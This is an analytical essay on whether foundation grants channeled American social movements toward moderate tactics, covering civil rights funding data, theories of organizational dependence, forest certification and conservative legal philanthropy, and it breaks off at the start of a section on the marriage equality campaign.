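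Haines collected figures on seven organizations for 1952 to 1970, counting money from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies, clubs and government. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan 1990) lists the organizations as Haines ranked them, from most moderate to most radical: the National Urban League, the NAACP, the Legal Defense Fund, the Southern Regional Council, SCLC, CORE and SNCC. The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total rose dramatically during the 1960s. After 1965, income generally fell for CORE and SNCC. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' income.

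The early increases cannot be due to SNCC, which students founded in 1960, or to Black power. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 and 1956 is a more likely cause, if protest caused them at all. General growth in giving explains only some of the later increase, since McCarthy and Zald found that grants for social participation grew much faster than foundation grants as a whole.

The Urban League also dominates the total. *Organizational Issues*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, charts Haines's data on a scale that runs to $16 million with the League and $3.5 million without it, so the League's peak income was several times that of any other group. The League worked mainly on jobs and housing, and Haines's figures include government money, so some of its growth may have come from a general expansion of social programs. But Ford's preference for the League over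 more confrontational groups still fits Haines's argument.

Morgan points out that 46 percent of Haines's income figures were estimated or missing. Haines also had no income figures for the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims, although he thought both groups had made white people more willing to accept the moderates. The broad pattern could hold even if many individual figures are wrong, since the League's gains and SNCC's losses were large. Small year-to-year changes are much less reliable.

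Haines also cited as evidence that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a period of intense unrest, and that these laws met demands the NAACP and the Urban League had made for years.

Experiments also give his argument some support. *The Radical Flank* reports two in which participants read a made-up newspaper article about a movement that was nonviolent, violent or a mixture of the two. A radical flank made people more willing to join or give money to the moderates in one experiment, and reduced support for the radicals in the other. Either result would widen the gap in support between a group like the Urban League and a group like SNCC. But the participants were only stating their intentions, and a foundation's trustees also have to think about Congress and their lawyers.

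The effect may also depend on timing. Robnett, Glasser and Trammell (2015), in *Waves of Contention*, find that under heavy state repression, a radical flank does not help before or at the peak of a wave of protest. If repression has eased, moderates gain by distancing themselves from radicals after the peak or after the government makes concessions. This fits the NAACP's gains in the late 1960s better than it fits the increases of the 1950s.

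### Jenkins and Eckert's test

J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert published the best-known test of the channeling thesis, "Channeling Black Insurgency", in 1986. They combined newspaper reports of movement events with data on funding from 1953 to 1980, and distinguished professional social movement organizations from indigenous ones.

Some civil rights groups are easy to classify in this way. The Legal Defense Fund was a law office without a mass membership. According to NCRP, SCLC worked through the minority of southern Black ministers who were willing to take part and recruit their parishioners. CORE is harder to place because it was biracial and drew many of its volunteers from the North, but it also pioneered the Freedom Rides.

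Jenkins and Eckert found that professional groups and elite money had not started the civil rights movement. Protest increased before the funding did, so McCarthy and Zald's theory does not fit the movement's beginning, though professional groups could still have mattered later.

They found that funders favored the more moderate organizations, especially as protest continued past the mid-1960s. But funders also gave some money to groups they knew were militant, apparently to support them rather than to make them more moderate.

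Jenkins and Eckert last asked whether the money explained the movement's decline. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison slides, disruption had already declined by the time funding for civil rights organizations fell after 1973. The money also did not seem to distract the movement from its Black power agenda. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that funders had channeled the movement's organizations in a more moderate direction.

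This conclusion differs from the co-optation view, in which grants led the groups causing trouble to give up protest and so shrank the movement. Jenkins and Eckert found that most of the money went to groups that were already fairly moderate, and they did not think it had ended the protests. In their account, funders mainly affected which organizations grew and survived. That account is compatible with the view that the protests would have declined at the same time without any grants.

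In *Black Liberation and the Foundations of Social Control*, Marshall (2015) makes the stronger claim that foundations promoted gradual reforms to protect the wealthy interests that dominated their boards. Jenkins and Eckert's yearly totals do not measure motives, so they do not refute this. The grants to militants seem to count against Marshall's argument, but Marshall could reply that a foundation may fund militants in order to influence them. Ford's staff said they funded CORE and SCLC for this reason.

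The timing of the grants is a bigger problem for the co-optation argument. Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone (2003), in *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997*, count 240 nonviolent Black protests in 1965, 61 in 1966 and 9 in 1973. The largest one-year fall came as the Ford Foundation was starting to fund civil rights work, before it had given most of its money. Smaller funders were already active, and their grants might have had some effect. But the largest grants came after most of the decline, so they can't have caused it.

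### Why grants that follow protest do not prove steering

The timing of grants can prove little, as an invented example shows. Suppose foundations in a country give civil rights groups $500,000 a year, plus $50,000 for every protest in the previous year. There were 10 protests in the year before the series begins. The last two columns give the number of protests that would have happened without grants, under two assumptions.

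| Year | Protests | Grants ($ million) | Protests without grants, if grants had no effect | Protests without grants, if grants drew people away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 1.0 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 100 | 2.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 60 | 5.5 | 60 | 95 |
| 5 | 30 | 3.5 | 30 | 80 |
| 6 | 20 | 2.0 | 20 | 60 |

Each year's grants depend only on the previous year's protests, so funding peaks a year after protest does. But a researcher who compared each year's grants with the change in protests that followed could easily conclude that money reduces protest. Protests rose by 30 and then 60 after the two years with grants of $1 million, and fell by 40, 30 and 10 after the years with larger grants.

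This would happen even if the grants had no effect. In year 3, the legislature might have passed the law the protesters wanted, and they went home. It would also happen if grant-funded jobs had drawn away the best organizers, in which case year 6 would have had 60 protests without the grants instead of 20. The researcher sees only the first three columns, which are the same in both cases.

Knowing who received grants helps only a little in showing that funders steered the movement. If $5 million of the $5.5 million granted in one year went to law offices, the funders clearly preferred lawsuits, but the protesters might still have stopped because of a new law. To show steering, a researcher needs to estimate what the protesters would have done without the grants, which newer statistical tests try to do.

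Foundation funding for the movement did not decline until 1973, eight years after protest peaked, so funders were not simply responding to the previous year's demonstrations. They may have been slow to start and stop giving, or they may have liked the work their grantees were doing by then.

### What the newspaper and grant figures miss

The Justice Department counted nearly 800 demonstrations in ten weeks of 1963. Jenkins and colleagues, who used the index of *The New York Times*, counted 133 protests in the whole year. Even if all 133 had taken place in those ten weeks, the newspaper count would include only about a sixth of the demonstrations. The comparison is rough because Jenkins and colleagues treat a protest that lasts several days as one event, but they clearly missed many demonstrations.

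They argue that using a single newspaper keeps its biases consistent over time. Protests are also more newsworthy than meetings, so the paper is more likely to report them. This is a reasonable defense if the *Times* missed roughly the same share of protests each year. But Oliver et al. (2022), in *Black Protests in the U.S.*, write that the Black movement continued after the 1960s but received much less news coverage. If so, some of the decline was in coverage rather than in protest, and more careful coding of the same newspaper would not fix it. Gaede and Oliver (2026), in *Racial Politics and News Media Coverage of Black Resistance to Police Violence*, found key differences in how the *Times* and two Black newspapers covered four episodes of protest in New York in the late 1990s. Black newspapers would be a useful check on the earlier figures too.

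Researchers also disagree about what to count. Minkoff (1995), in *Interorganizational Influences on the Founding of African American Organizations, 1955-1985*, reports Jenkins and Eckert's yearly totals as 108 events in 1979 and 122 in 1980. The later series by Jenkins and colleagues has 15 protests in 1979 and 11 in 1980. Jenkins and Eckert saw signs of a renewal in 1980, but the later series shows none.

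The later series covers only nonviolent protests, such as marches, sit-ins and boycotts. McAdam's broader category of movement-initiated events included meetings and press releases, and the size of the gap suggests that Jenkins and Eckert's did too. If a movement replaced its sit-ins with press conferences, the broad count might hardly change, even though the channeling thesis predicts exactly this shift toward institutional tactics.

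Figures on foundation grants also leave out gifts from individuals. SNCC got little from foundations, so foundation records would show almost nothing of its loss of income after 1965. Haines's figures do show this loss, because he counted individual donors. A militant group that lost its donors may have cut staff and organized fewer protests, even if no foundation was involved. Or it may have lost the donors because it was already falling apart.

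### New organizations

Debra Minkoff studied the founding of new groups, which Jenkins and Eckert's totals do not capture well. She used a national directory of associations to identify 214 Black organizations active between 1955 and 1985. Only 15 were protest groups. Another 78 were advocacy groups, which used institutional tactics to change policy, and 78 combined advocacy with services. The remaining 43 provided services such as job training and scholarships. Minkoff warns that the directory probably missed many small, radical or short-lived groups.

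She estimated how the number of new groups each year varied with the number of existing groups, the level of protest, Black educational attainment, and foundation and corporate giving. In her main estimates, an extra $1 billion in giving was associated with about a third more new advocacy groups and roughly three times as many new service groups. She suggests that protest leads to "reactive funding", which goes to moderate groups and helps new ones form.

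Her measure of funding is too broad to establish this, because it covers all foundation and corporate giving in the United States, including gifts to universities and hospitals. Giving and Black advocacy grew over the same decades, so many other changes of the 1970s could have produced the same result. Minkoff also did not show that money favored moderates over protesters. In her fullest model, giving has a slightly larger estimated effect on new protest groups than on new service groups, but the estimate for protest groups is very uncertain because it is based on only 15 groups.

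Minkoff found little sign of a radical flank effect. If militants helped moderates, more protest groups should have led to more new advocacy and service groups. Instead, more protest groups and more protest events were both associated with fewer new advocacy groups. For service groups, the estimate changed from positive to negative when she controlled for education. Such reversals are not surprising with only 31 years of data and several closely related variables.

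Haines could still be right, because he studied the income of existing organizations. Militancy may have brought the Urban League more money without leading anyone to start a similar organization. Minkoff thinks protest competed with moderate groups for members and sponsors. People who could join a sit-in may have had less interest in starting an advocacy organization.

Professional advocacy groups do not always displace membership groups. Edward Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner found no evidence that groups without members had grown as a share of advocacy organizations since the 1960s. In the peace, women's and human rights fields, these groups had not displaced membership groups, which gave them a base to build on. These movements differ from the civil rights movement, but the finding makes it less likely that growth in professional staff must reduce participation.

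### Other reasons for the decline

In 2003, Jenkins and colleagues tried to explain why protest rose and fell over fifty years. They used regression, which estimates how protest varies with one factor while holding the others constant. Protest was more frequent when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress, when northern Democrats were strong under a Democratic president, and when the income gap between Black and white families was larger. Protest also rose with deaths in the Vietnam War, up to a point.

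NAACP membership was also associated with more protest, which counts against Piven and Cloward's view that formal organizations dampen protest. But protests can bring in members, and the association was no longer statistically significant once the model controlled for moderate and very high unemployment.

The study also gives a rival explanation for the decline. Each additional Black member of Congress was associated with about 11 percent fewer protests. Between 1965 and 1973 the number of Black members rose from 5 to 17, which on this estimate would reduce protest by about three quarters. Jenkins and colleagues think that once Black Americans had representatives in Congress, ordinary politics became an easier way to get results. If so, political success would have channeled the movement toward institutional tactics even without grants.

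The study's models account for about 90 percent of the variation in protest and include no measure of grants. This does not rule out an effect of grants, because Black representation grew fairly steadily, as did many other things, and a regression on fifty yearly observations cannot easily separate them. One of the study's strongest results is that protest was much more frequent in the years before 1968 when a Republican president or vice president ran for the White House. But this happened only in 1956 and 1960, which were also the years of the Montgomery boycott and the first sit-ins.

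Grants may also have reduced protest by helping the movement win. Foundations had paid for voter registration through the Voter Education Project, and more Black voters led to the election of more Black officials. If that made marches less necessary, the grants contributed to the decline in protest, but through gains that most marchers would have welcomed.

McAdam also attributes the decline to the breakdown of agreement among the major civil rights groups in the late 1960s. Donors could have made these splits worse by rewarding one side, but the groups' serious disagreements about integration, nonviolence and the Vietnam War did not depend on funding.

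Repression is harder to assess. Jenkins and colleagues had no measure of police violence, which they note may have encouraged protest by winning the movement outside sympathy. Repression could also have frightened people away or put organizers in jail. They also had only national totals, although much of the early protest took place in the South. Their figures would show the same decline in protest whether the police broke up a town's movement or a grant turned it toward voter registration.

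## Theories of how grant dependence changes tactics, 1977 to 2007

A grant can change a movement's tactics only by changing what someone in the movement decides to do, and yearly totals of grants and protests don't record those decisions. From the late 1970s, sociologists proposed several ways outside money might affect them. Some of the most influential ideas came from general theories of organizations, which were meant to apply to businesses and hospitals as much as to protest groups.

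### Dependence on one funder

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that organizations depend on outsiders for resources, which gives those outsiders influence over them. An outsider has more influence when the organization badly needs the resource, when the outsider can freely decide who gets it, and when the organization can't easily get it elsewhere. This argument became known as resource dependence theory. Francis's account of movement capture relies on much the same conditions.

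MALDEF fits the theory. It relied heavily on Ford, and its lawyers stopped defending arrested activists when Ford told them to. SCLC, which had many other donors, took Ford's money and still went ahead with its Washington campaign. But MALDEF also owed its existence to Ford, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of relying on Ford for money. Foundations can also depend on the groups they fund, because a foundation that wants to pay for a certain kind of lawsuit may find only one group able to bring it.

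A hypothetical environmental group illustrates how this might work. It spends $1 million a year, has ten staff who cost $75,000 each, and gets 60 percent of its income from one foundation. Its $250,000 in reserves would cover three months of spending.

| | With the grant | After losing the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation grant | $600,000 | $0 |
| Other income | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Payroll | $750,000 (ten staff) | $225,000 (three staff) |
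| Rent, travel and other costs | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Left over | $0 | $25,000 |

If the foundation does not renew the grant and the group cuts nothing, the group will spend about $83,000 a month, take in about $33,000, and run out of reserves in five months. After that, it can pay only three people, even if it cuts its other costs by $100,000 a year.

Suppose the director is considering blockading a pipeline site. Nobody at the foundation has ever mentioned blockades, but she guesses that one would raise the chance of losing the grant from 5 to 15 percent. The expected cost is 10 percent of $600,000, or $60,000, which she might accept for an important campaign. But she would also face a 15 percent chance of having to lay off seven of the group's ten staff.

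If ten foundations gave $60,000 each, and each was as likely to withdraw as a single funder, the expected loss would still be $60,000. But losing one grant would eliminate less than one job, and if the foundations decided independently, the chance of losing five or more grants would be only about 1 percent. Program officers talk to each other, so the real chance would be higher. Still, a director with ten funders has much less to fear from a blockade than a director with one.

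### Caution before any demand

The director could ask the foundation what it thinks of blockades, but a program officer who would have ignored a blockade might feel obliged to object if asked. Dropping the idea is safer. The foundation then has no reason to complain, and its files contain no evidence that it influenced the group.

This kind of self-censorship is therefore hard to document, although some letters and interviews, such as Walter White's 1930 letters to Morris Ernst of the Garland Fund, show people trying to guess what a funder wants. *Movement Professionalization* (Holland 2004) describes a community group in Knoxville, Tennessee, that left its first grant in the bank for months. According to the organizer it eventually hired, the members "were so scared that they would mess it up". They were afraid of wasting the money, not of offending anyone with a protest, but their reaction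 shows how nervous a first grant can make people.

Foundation staff may censor themselves as well. Erica Kohl-Arenas, who studied philanthropy among California farmworkers, told the Niskanen Center that funders there would not support strikes, boycotts, picket lines or unionization. She also found that many foundation employees believed in the movements they wanted to fund but had to work within their institutions' limits. Such an employee might try to help an organizer by advising them to leave a strike out of their proposal.

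Freeman points out that most movements have no hierarchy, so a leader or a small committee does not always decide how a movement will act. The director in the example can keep her staff away from the pipeline, but she can't keep away the group's volunteers or a rival group with no grants to lose.

### Staff with careers

Paid staff may become cautious even if their group's income is secure. A conviction for trespass could make their next job harder to get, and someone who hopes to work for a larger organization has reason to learn the skills it hires for. *Reinvigorating The Study of Organizational Processes in Social Movements* (2006) recommends thinking of activists as part of a labor market, which helps show how employers in one part of a movement might influence behavior in another.

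Suzanne Staggenborg tested some of these ideas in a 1988 study of pro-choice organizations. She distinguished entrepreneurs, who start movement groups, from professional managers, who make careers of running groups that have or are developing a formal structure. Entrepreneurs may later get paid for their work, but they do not usually move from cause to cause. Managers seldom start movements. They introduce set procedures and a division of labor, partly to keep money coming in, and this structure makes it easier for a group to lobby and go to court.

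NARAL, the national abortion rights group, is the best-known example. It became more professional and formal after the Supreme Court legalized abortion in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* says this change helped NARAL survive and made lobbying and litigation easier. Meanwhile, local activists protected clinics and escorted women past protesters. *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences in the Online Abortion Rights and Antiabortion* (2012) associates the trend toward professional organizations with less tactical innovation, and contrasts it with the lone activists of the antiabortion movement.

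Staggenborg wrote that managers were "likely to care very much about the cause", and that formal organizations "do not necessarily defuse protest". Her study is better evidence that managers stabilize groups than that they stop protests. *Roe* also changed what the movement needed, since people defending a court ruling will want lawyers and lobbyists no matter who runs their organizations.

The pro-choice movement poses another problem for the channeling thesis. According to a summary of John McCarthy's work in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, the movement relied on scattered donors. If its professional staff made it more moderate, they did so without a dominant foundation. A researcher who found the same change in a foundation-funded group therefore could not assume that the foundation had caused it.

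### Reports and countable results

A project grant normally commits a group to specific tasks, such as training 200 tenants or publishing two reports. Staff count what they complete, report the totals and cite them in the next application. They spend less time on work they can't count. The results of a sit-in are hard to report because a landlord may give in a year later, or never, and will probably deny that the sit-in was a reason.

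The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors leery of supporting grassroots organizing need to rethink how they evaluate* attributes a bias against grassroots organizing to the internal structures of many foundations, and argues that it begins long before a program officer makes a decision. The Voter Education Project shows how the choice of measure can affect funding. Each new voter cost the project far more in Mississippi than in Georgia, and Wiley Branton stopped funding the Mississippi work. If he had counted news stories about the denial of the vote instead of new voters, the Mississippi work might have looked like good value.

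Branton had other reasons for leaving, though, including the government's failure to protect registration workers. And counting results favors training and voter registration over both sit-ins and major lawsuits, so it does not favor institutional tactics in general. The NAACP's school lawsuits took two decades to reach *Brown*, and an impatient funder would have found them disappointing for most of that time.

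### Copying other groups

In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organizations in the same line of work become so similar. Governments and funders impose requirements on them, professionals with the same training bring the same habits to each job, and managers who are unsure what works copy organizations that seem successful.

A funder's preferences could spread to groups it has never funded if those groups copy its grantees. If a law center with a foundation grant has a good office and regular press coverage, a new group may decide that serious organizations have lawyers. A study comparing grantees with groups without grants would then underestimate the funder's influence, because both would have become more moderate.

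The growth of public interest law in the early 1970s looks like imitation, since the founders of NRDC and MALDEF both took the NAACP's lawyers as a model. But the victory in *Brown* was a good reason to imitate those lawyers however much funding they had, so these cases don't necessarily show that founders copied them because they were well funded.

Levitsky (2007), in *Niche Activism*, notes that organizations within American movements often differ in their tactics and in how they govern themselves, and that these differences can help them compete for resources and supporters. If six groups in a city file lawsuits and only one organizes rent strikes, that one may have an easier time finding members, and perhaps a donor who no longer wants to fund lawsuits.

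### Tax and registration rules

John McCarthy, David Britt and Mark Wolfson argued in 1991 that the American state channels movements through its rules for nonprofit organizations. A group that wants tax-deductible gifts, cheaper postage or permission to solicit donations will usually need a legal form, a board and proper accounts, and it may have to limit its political work. Groups with very different aims end up with similar structures that are easier to combine with institutional tactics.

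The conditions that settled NRDC's dispute with the IRS are a clear case of channeling. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 gave foundations further reasons to prefer grantees that could handle paperwork.

An organization supported entirely by $20 gifts must also follow these rules if it wants those gifts to be deductible. Some of the apparent influence of foundations may therefore come from the tax code. A researcher could check this by comparing grantees with member-funded groups of the same tax status. Groups can divide their work between two organizations, or leave the illegal part to people with no tax status to lose.

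### Losing the members who could replace the money

Dues could free a group from its main funder. To replace a $600,000 grant with dues of $30, the group in the example would need 20,000 members. Recruiting them would take years of mailings, meetings and phone calls, and while the grant lasts, the staff have more urgent work. Local chapters close and the mailing list goes out of date. By the time the foundation asks for something the group dislikes, the group can't afford to refuse, and it has lost the people it would need for a large demonstration.

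Groups that are good at raising money nationally often struggle to stay strong locally, even when the money comes from members. According to a University of Wisconsin–Madison summary, Pamela Oliver and Mark Furman's study of the right-wing John Birch Society found that people who send money to a national organization may have little interest in local activism.

The Knoxville group that was afraid to spend its first grant is evidence against a simple version of the theory. It formed in 1982 to save a health program for poor people, and later renamed itself Solutions to Issues of Concern to Knoxvillians. In an early campaign, its members told a reluctant hospital that they would hold their community meeting there if its administrators would not meet them. The next day's newspaper reported that the health plan had won approval.

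The group used the grant to hire its first organizer in 1984. After he left, it hired several others in turn, and for almost a year around 1990 it had no paid staff. Volunteers kept it running but took on no new campaigns. It recovered after hiring a director in 1991. By the time of Holland's study, most of its money came from large foundations, but its members were still people directly affected by the problems it worked on, and it was still protesting. Holland concluded that professional staff had strengthened the membership.

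Holland was a member of the group and sat on its board, so she was not a neutral observer, and a study of one surviving group cannot show how often grants have this effect. The year without staff also suggests that the group depended on paid staff. But broader research also gives little support to the idea that staff drive out members. Kleidman (1994) found that paid professionals had mixed effects on volunteers in three peace campaigns, and Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner (2011), in *Replacing Members with Managers?*, found no general displacement of membership groups.

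### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these processes can affect a group at once, and most would have similar visible effects after ten years, so a researcher needs evidence that fits one explanation better than the others.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource dependence | Groups give in to a funder more often as its share of their income rises | Groups with one dominant funder defy it as often as groups with many |
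| Self-censorship | Minutes or letters show staff dropping a protest because of what a funder might think | Groups with secure long-term money avoid the same protests |
| Staff careers | Tactics change soon after a group hires professional managers, whoever pays them | The change came before the managers, or the managers keep organizing protests |
| Countable results | Staff shift toward whatever their reports count, and shift again when the funder counts something else | Groups that report to nobody make the same shift |
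| Imitation | Groups without grants adopt a grantee's methods after it becomes prosperous | They adopted those methods earlier, or moved into work nobody else was doing |
| Tax and registration rules | Groups change tactics when they apply for tax-exempt status or when the rules change | Groups with and without the status use the same tactics |
| Loss of members | Recruitment falls after a large grant, followed by demonstrations that need a crowd | Staff paid by the grant recruit more members |

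### Forest certification

The processes in the table mostly change what particular groups do. In his 2007 article "How Foundations Shape Social Movements", the sociologist Tim Bartley argued that foundations can also change a movement by building a new field and drawing existing groups into it. He studied forest certification, in which inspectors check whether a forest meets a standard and, if it does, its owner can sell the wood with a label.

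In the 1980s, activists worried about tropical forests began to use boycotts. Rainforest Action Network (RAN), founded in 1985, launched its first in 1987 against Burger King, which was buying beef from ranches on cleared land in Central America. Burger King's sales fell by 12 percent and it canceled $35 million of beef contracts, according to *An Interview with Michael Brune, executive director of the Rainforest Action Network* (Butler, 2007). Activists also called for boycotts of tropical timber.

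A boycott of all tropical timber hurts careful and careless loggers alike, so it gives neither a reason to improve. Certification was supposed to reward the careful ones. According to a later book by Bartley, the Rainforest Alliance, an American group, certified the state teak plantations of Java in 1990. Governments failed to agree on a forest treaty at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, and the next year environmental groups and retailers helped create the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) to set a common standard.

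A wood label is useless without standards, inspectors to apply them, and customers who want the wood. Bartley argued that foundations coordinated their grants to develop all three together. They supported certification as an alternative to disruptive boycotts, and brought protest groups into the project to press companies to buy certified wood. The program of an October 1999 meeting held by Forest Trends (1999), a forestry organization, gives some idea of who was involved. Officers of the Ford Foundation and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund were to speak one evening, and the next morning a speaker from IKEA and an invited speaker from Home Depot were to discuss what customers expected of certified wood.

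Foundation grants do not seem to have moderated the tactics of the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), which had pressed Home Depot to change its buying. Wrong Kind of Green, a website hostile to foundation-funded environmentalism, lists Ford and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund among the donors that gave RAN more than $100,000 in a single year, and treats such money as a means of co-opting activists. But Rainforest Action Network (2007) reported campaigns that year over old-growth forests, agribusiness, banks and oil, and credited its methods with persuading more than 400 companies to adopt environmental policies. RAN's own count may be generous, but a group that had given up confronting companies would not have been running four such campaigns.

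Certification changed what a successful protest achieved. Activists had used boycotts to keep tropical timber out of stores. Once certification was available, they could threaten a boycott to get a store to sell labeled wood instead, which was easy for the store to agree to. A researcher who recorded the Rainforest Action Network's tactics before and after each grant might find no change, even though the field around it had moved from stopping the timber trade toward regulating it through the market. Certification also depended on continued protest, because retailers had less reason to pay for labels if they didn't fear a boycott.

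Whether this moderated the movement's goals depends partly on how well certification works. In *Trading in Credibility*, a Rainforest Foundation UK report, Counsell and Loraas used case studies from several countries to question the FSC's credibility. Bloomfield (2012), in *Is forest certification a hegemonic force?*, asked whether the FSC had become dominant enough to crowd out other approaches. Mongabay's *Timber certification is not enough to save rainforests* (2010) reports that RAN's activists supported the FSC but wanted stronger government measures against deforestation, so even after joining the field they did not think certification was enough.

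Bartley's earlier research makes it harder to say how much foundations mattered, because its explanations of certification don't require them. Bartley (2003), in *Certifying Forests and Factories*, compares forest products with clothing, where labor campaigners also ended up with certification schemes. He attributes certification in both industries to activist campaigns against companies and to a political climate that favored markets over regulation. Bartley (2004), in *Certified Globalization*, written for a general audience, likewise traces certification to years of bruising fights involving companies.

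The two arguments are compatible if companies and activists were already looking for something like certification, and foundations made it larger and better organized. The case for foundation influence would be stronger if foundation files showed that program officers planned the campaigns for certified wood before the protest groups asked for it. It would be weaker if groups with no foundation money had made the same demand first, or if clothing certification had spread as quickly without similar grants.

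## Conservative legal philanthropy and the marriage equality campaign, 1973 to 2015

Conservative donors built their own legal field, partly in response to the one the Ford Foundation had funded. After the first law firms they funded did badly, they spent decades supporting scholars, students and courses for judges. Around 2001, gay rights donors began funding a campaign to legalize same-sex marriage nationwide, which the Supreme Court did in 2015. Both efforts kept to institutional tactics and achieved many of their goals. Funders may have kept them moderate, or may just have backed people who would have gone to court anyway.

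### The first conservative law firms

In 1971 Lewis Powell, who had also advised Ford on environmental law, wrote a memo urging the US Chamber of Commerce to defend business in court. Pacific Legal Foundation opened in California in 1973, and other regional firms followed. In *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), the political scientist Steven Teles describes how these firms disappointed their supporters. According to a review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books, businesses dominated the firms, which resisted specializing and kept their distance from Washington. The firms mostly wrote amicus briefs, which are comments on other people's lawsuits, and chose cases that interested their business patrons.

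An amicus brief is cheap to file, but the parties' lawyers choose the client, the facts and the main arguments. Ties to business also made the conservative law firms less persuasive. According to City Journal's *Unfinished Legal Business*, the firms took on important cases but could not fully escape the charge that they were "stalking horses for business interests".

Michael Horowitz, a former liberal Democrat, criticized the firms in a report widely circulated among conservative foundations. Historians usually date it to 1980, though City Journal puts it in the late 1970s. Horowitz thought conservatives needed to attract talented young lawyers and make a moral case of their own, which was hard while they seemed to be working for business. The Atlantic's *The Other Memo That Started the Conservative Legal Movement* argues that his report did more than Powell's memo to put conservatives on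 a successful path.

A second generation of law firms, including the Center for Individual Rights and the Institute for Justice, did better. They represented clients of their own, such as small-business owners fighting licensing rules. Teles attributes the improvement to a shift in power from business interests to people with cultural and intellectual motives. As resource dependence theory predicts, the first firms followed their patrons' wishes, but the patrons gained little from this.

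### Olin and the Federalist Society

The John M. Olin Foundation, set up by a chemicals and ammunition manufacturer, became the leading patron of law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to judge legal rules. It paid for programs at Chicago, Yale, Harvard and other law schools. It also supported the Federalist Society, which conservative law students started in 1982.

The Federalist Society holds debates and conferences but does not bring lawsuits or take positions on policy. A foundation that judged grantees by cases won would have had no reason to fund it, and a student who joined in 1982 was unlikely to become a federal judge for many years. But FindLaw's *The Successes and Failures of Political Conservatism in Legal Academia and Practice* describes how the Society became a source of federal judges and of staff for Republican administrations.

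In Teles's account, Olin and similar funders gave people they trusted considerable freedom and kept supporting them before their work had produced much. Unrestricted money let a grantee drop a failing project without asking permission. Backing a person also protected the donor's investment if an institution lost interest. The Law and Economics Center, which Henry Manne founded at the University of Miami in 1974, moved to Emory University in 1980 and later to George Mason University, so a donor committed to Miami would have lost the project after six years.

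These investments addressed a problem that winning elections had not solved. Richard Nixon appointed four Supreme Court justices in his first term, but three of them joined the 1973 decision legalizing abortion. In *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, Somin (2009) says Teles's most important finding is that changing the law requires both demand from voters or interest groups and a supply of trained advocates, law firms and sympathetic judges.

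Judging patience only by the cases where it paid off is misleading, because donors who had waited just as patiently for the first regional firms to improve would have wasted their money. Teles studied both the failures and the successes, so his account is more convincing than a history of the Federalist Society alone would be. But he compares only a few organizations, and they differed in much more than the terms of their grants.

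### Teaching economics to judges

Manne's best-known program was a two-week economics course for federal judges, which ran from 1976 to 1998. Foundations and corporations with an interest in less regulation paid for much of it. Teles quotes Manne recalling that he wrote to eleven major corporations, stressing antitrust law, and received $10,000 from each within weeks. Those donors were probably more concerned with their own legal problems than with the distant future.

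The course paid the judges' expenses at a beachside hotel and let them bring their families. Milton Friedman taught there. Liberal economists such as Paul Samuelson also taught, but mostly on uncontroversial subjects. George Priest, a regular instructor, said that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended.

Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, tested whether the course changed the judges' decisions. They compared judges who attended in different years, because judges who attended already differed from those who stayed away. For example, one judge might have attended in 1980 and a colleague on the same court in 1984. If the first judge began voting against regulators more often in 1981 and the second did not, the difference would count toward the estimated effect of the course.

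This works only if the year a judge attended was unrelated to changes already under way in the judge's thinking. The organizers admitted judges in the order they applied, and from 1977 into the late 1980s more applied than the course could take, so when a judge attended depended partly on chance. Courts also assign cases largely at random, which makes it less likely that judges who had attended were simply hearing different cases.

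The October 2024 manuscript by Ash and colleagues gives these estimates:

| Outcome | Change after attending | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeals court opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations, or 0.5 in the years before 1987 | The effect fades in the long run |
| Votes against labor and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points | Some judges may have been moving this way before they attended |
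| Conservative votes in labor and regulation cases | Up 30 percentage points within six years | The sample is small, and another estimate is only 5 points |
| Giving a convicted defendant a prison sentence | Up 6 percentage points | The course did not emphasize criminal law |
| Length of prison sentences | Up 19.6 percent | The result is more sensitive to the statistical method |

The result for regulatory agencies is the most relevant to what the donors wanted, but in most versions of the analysis, judges were already becoming more likely to vote against the agencies in the three years before they took the course. Under some reasonable changes to the method, this earlier trend disappears and the effect of the course remains, but Ash and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that judges enrolled because their views were shifting. The effect disappears when the analysis gives equal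 weight to every case instead of to every year a judge was on the court.

In an earlier abstract, Ash and colleagues also claimed that the course led to more conservative rulings in economics cases and more lenient antitrust enforcement. Neither claim is in the published abstract. The antitrust analysis covered only about 100 cases, too few to show whether Manne's corporate donors got what he had promised them.

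Even if the course made judges more conservative, it explains only a small part of the courts' move to the right. Conservative voting by appeals court judges rose by about 20 percentage points between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. If the course raised conservative voting by 5 points among the 40 percent of judges who attended, it added 2 points overall, or a tenth of the increase. The less reliable 30-point estimate would imply a much larger share.

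Most researchers who study channeling look at how grants affect activists, but Manne's donors paid to educate the judges who would hear the activists' cases. If judges become more skeptical of regulation, a company or a conservative law firm has a better chance of winning a lawsuit even if its tactics stay the same. Grants can therefore make institutional tactics more attractive by making them more likely to succeed.

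### Funding the marriage campaign

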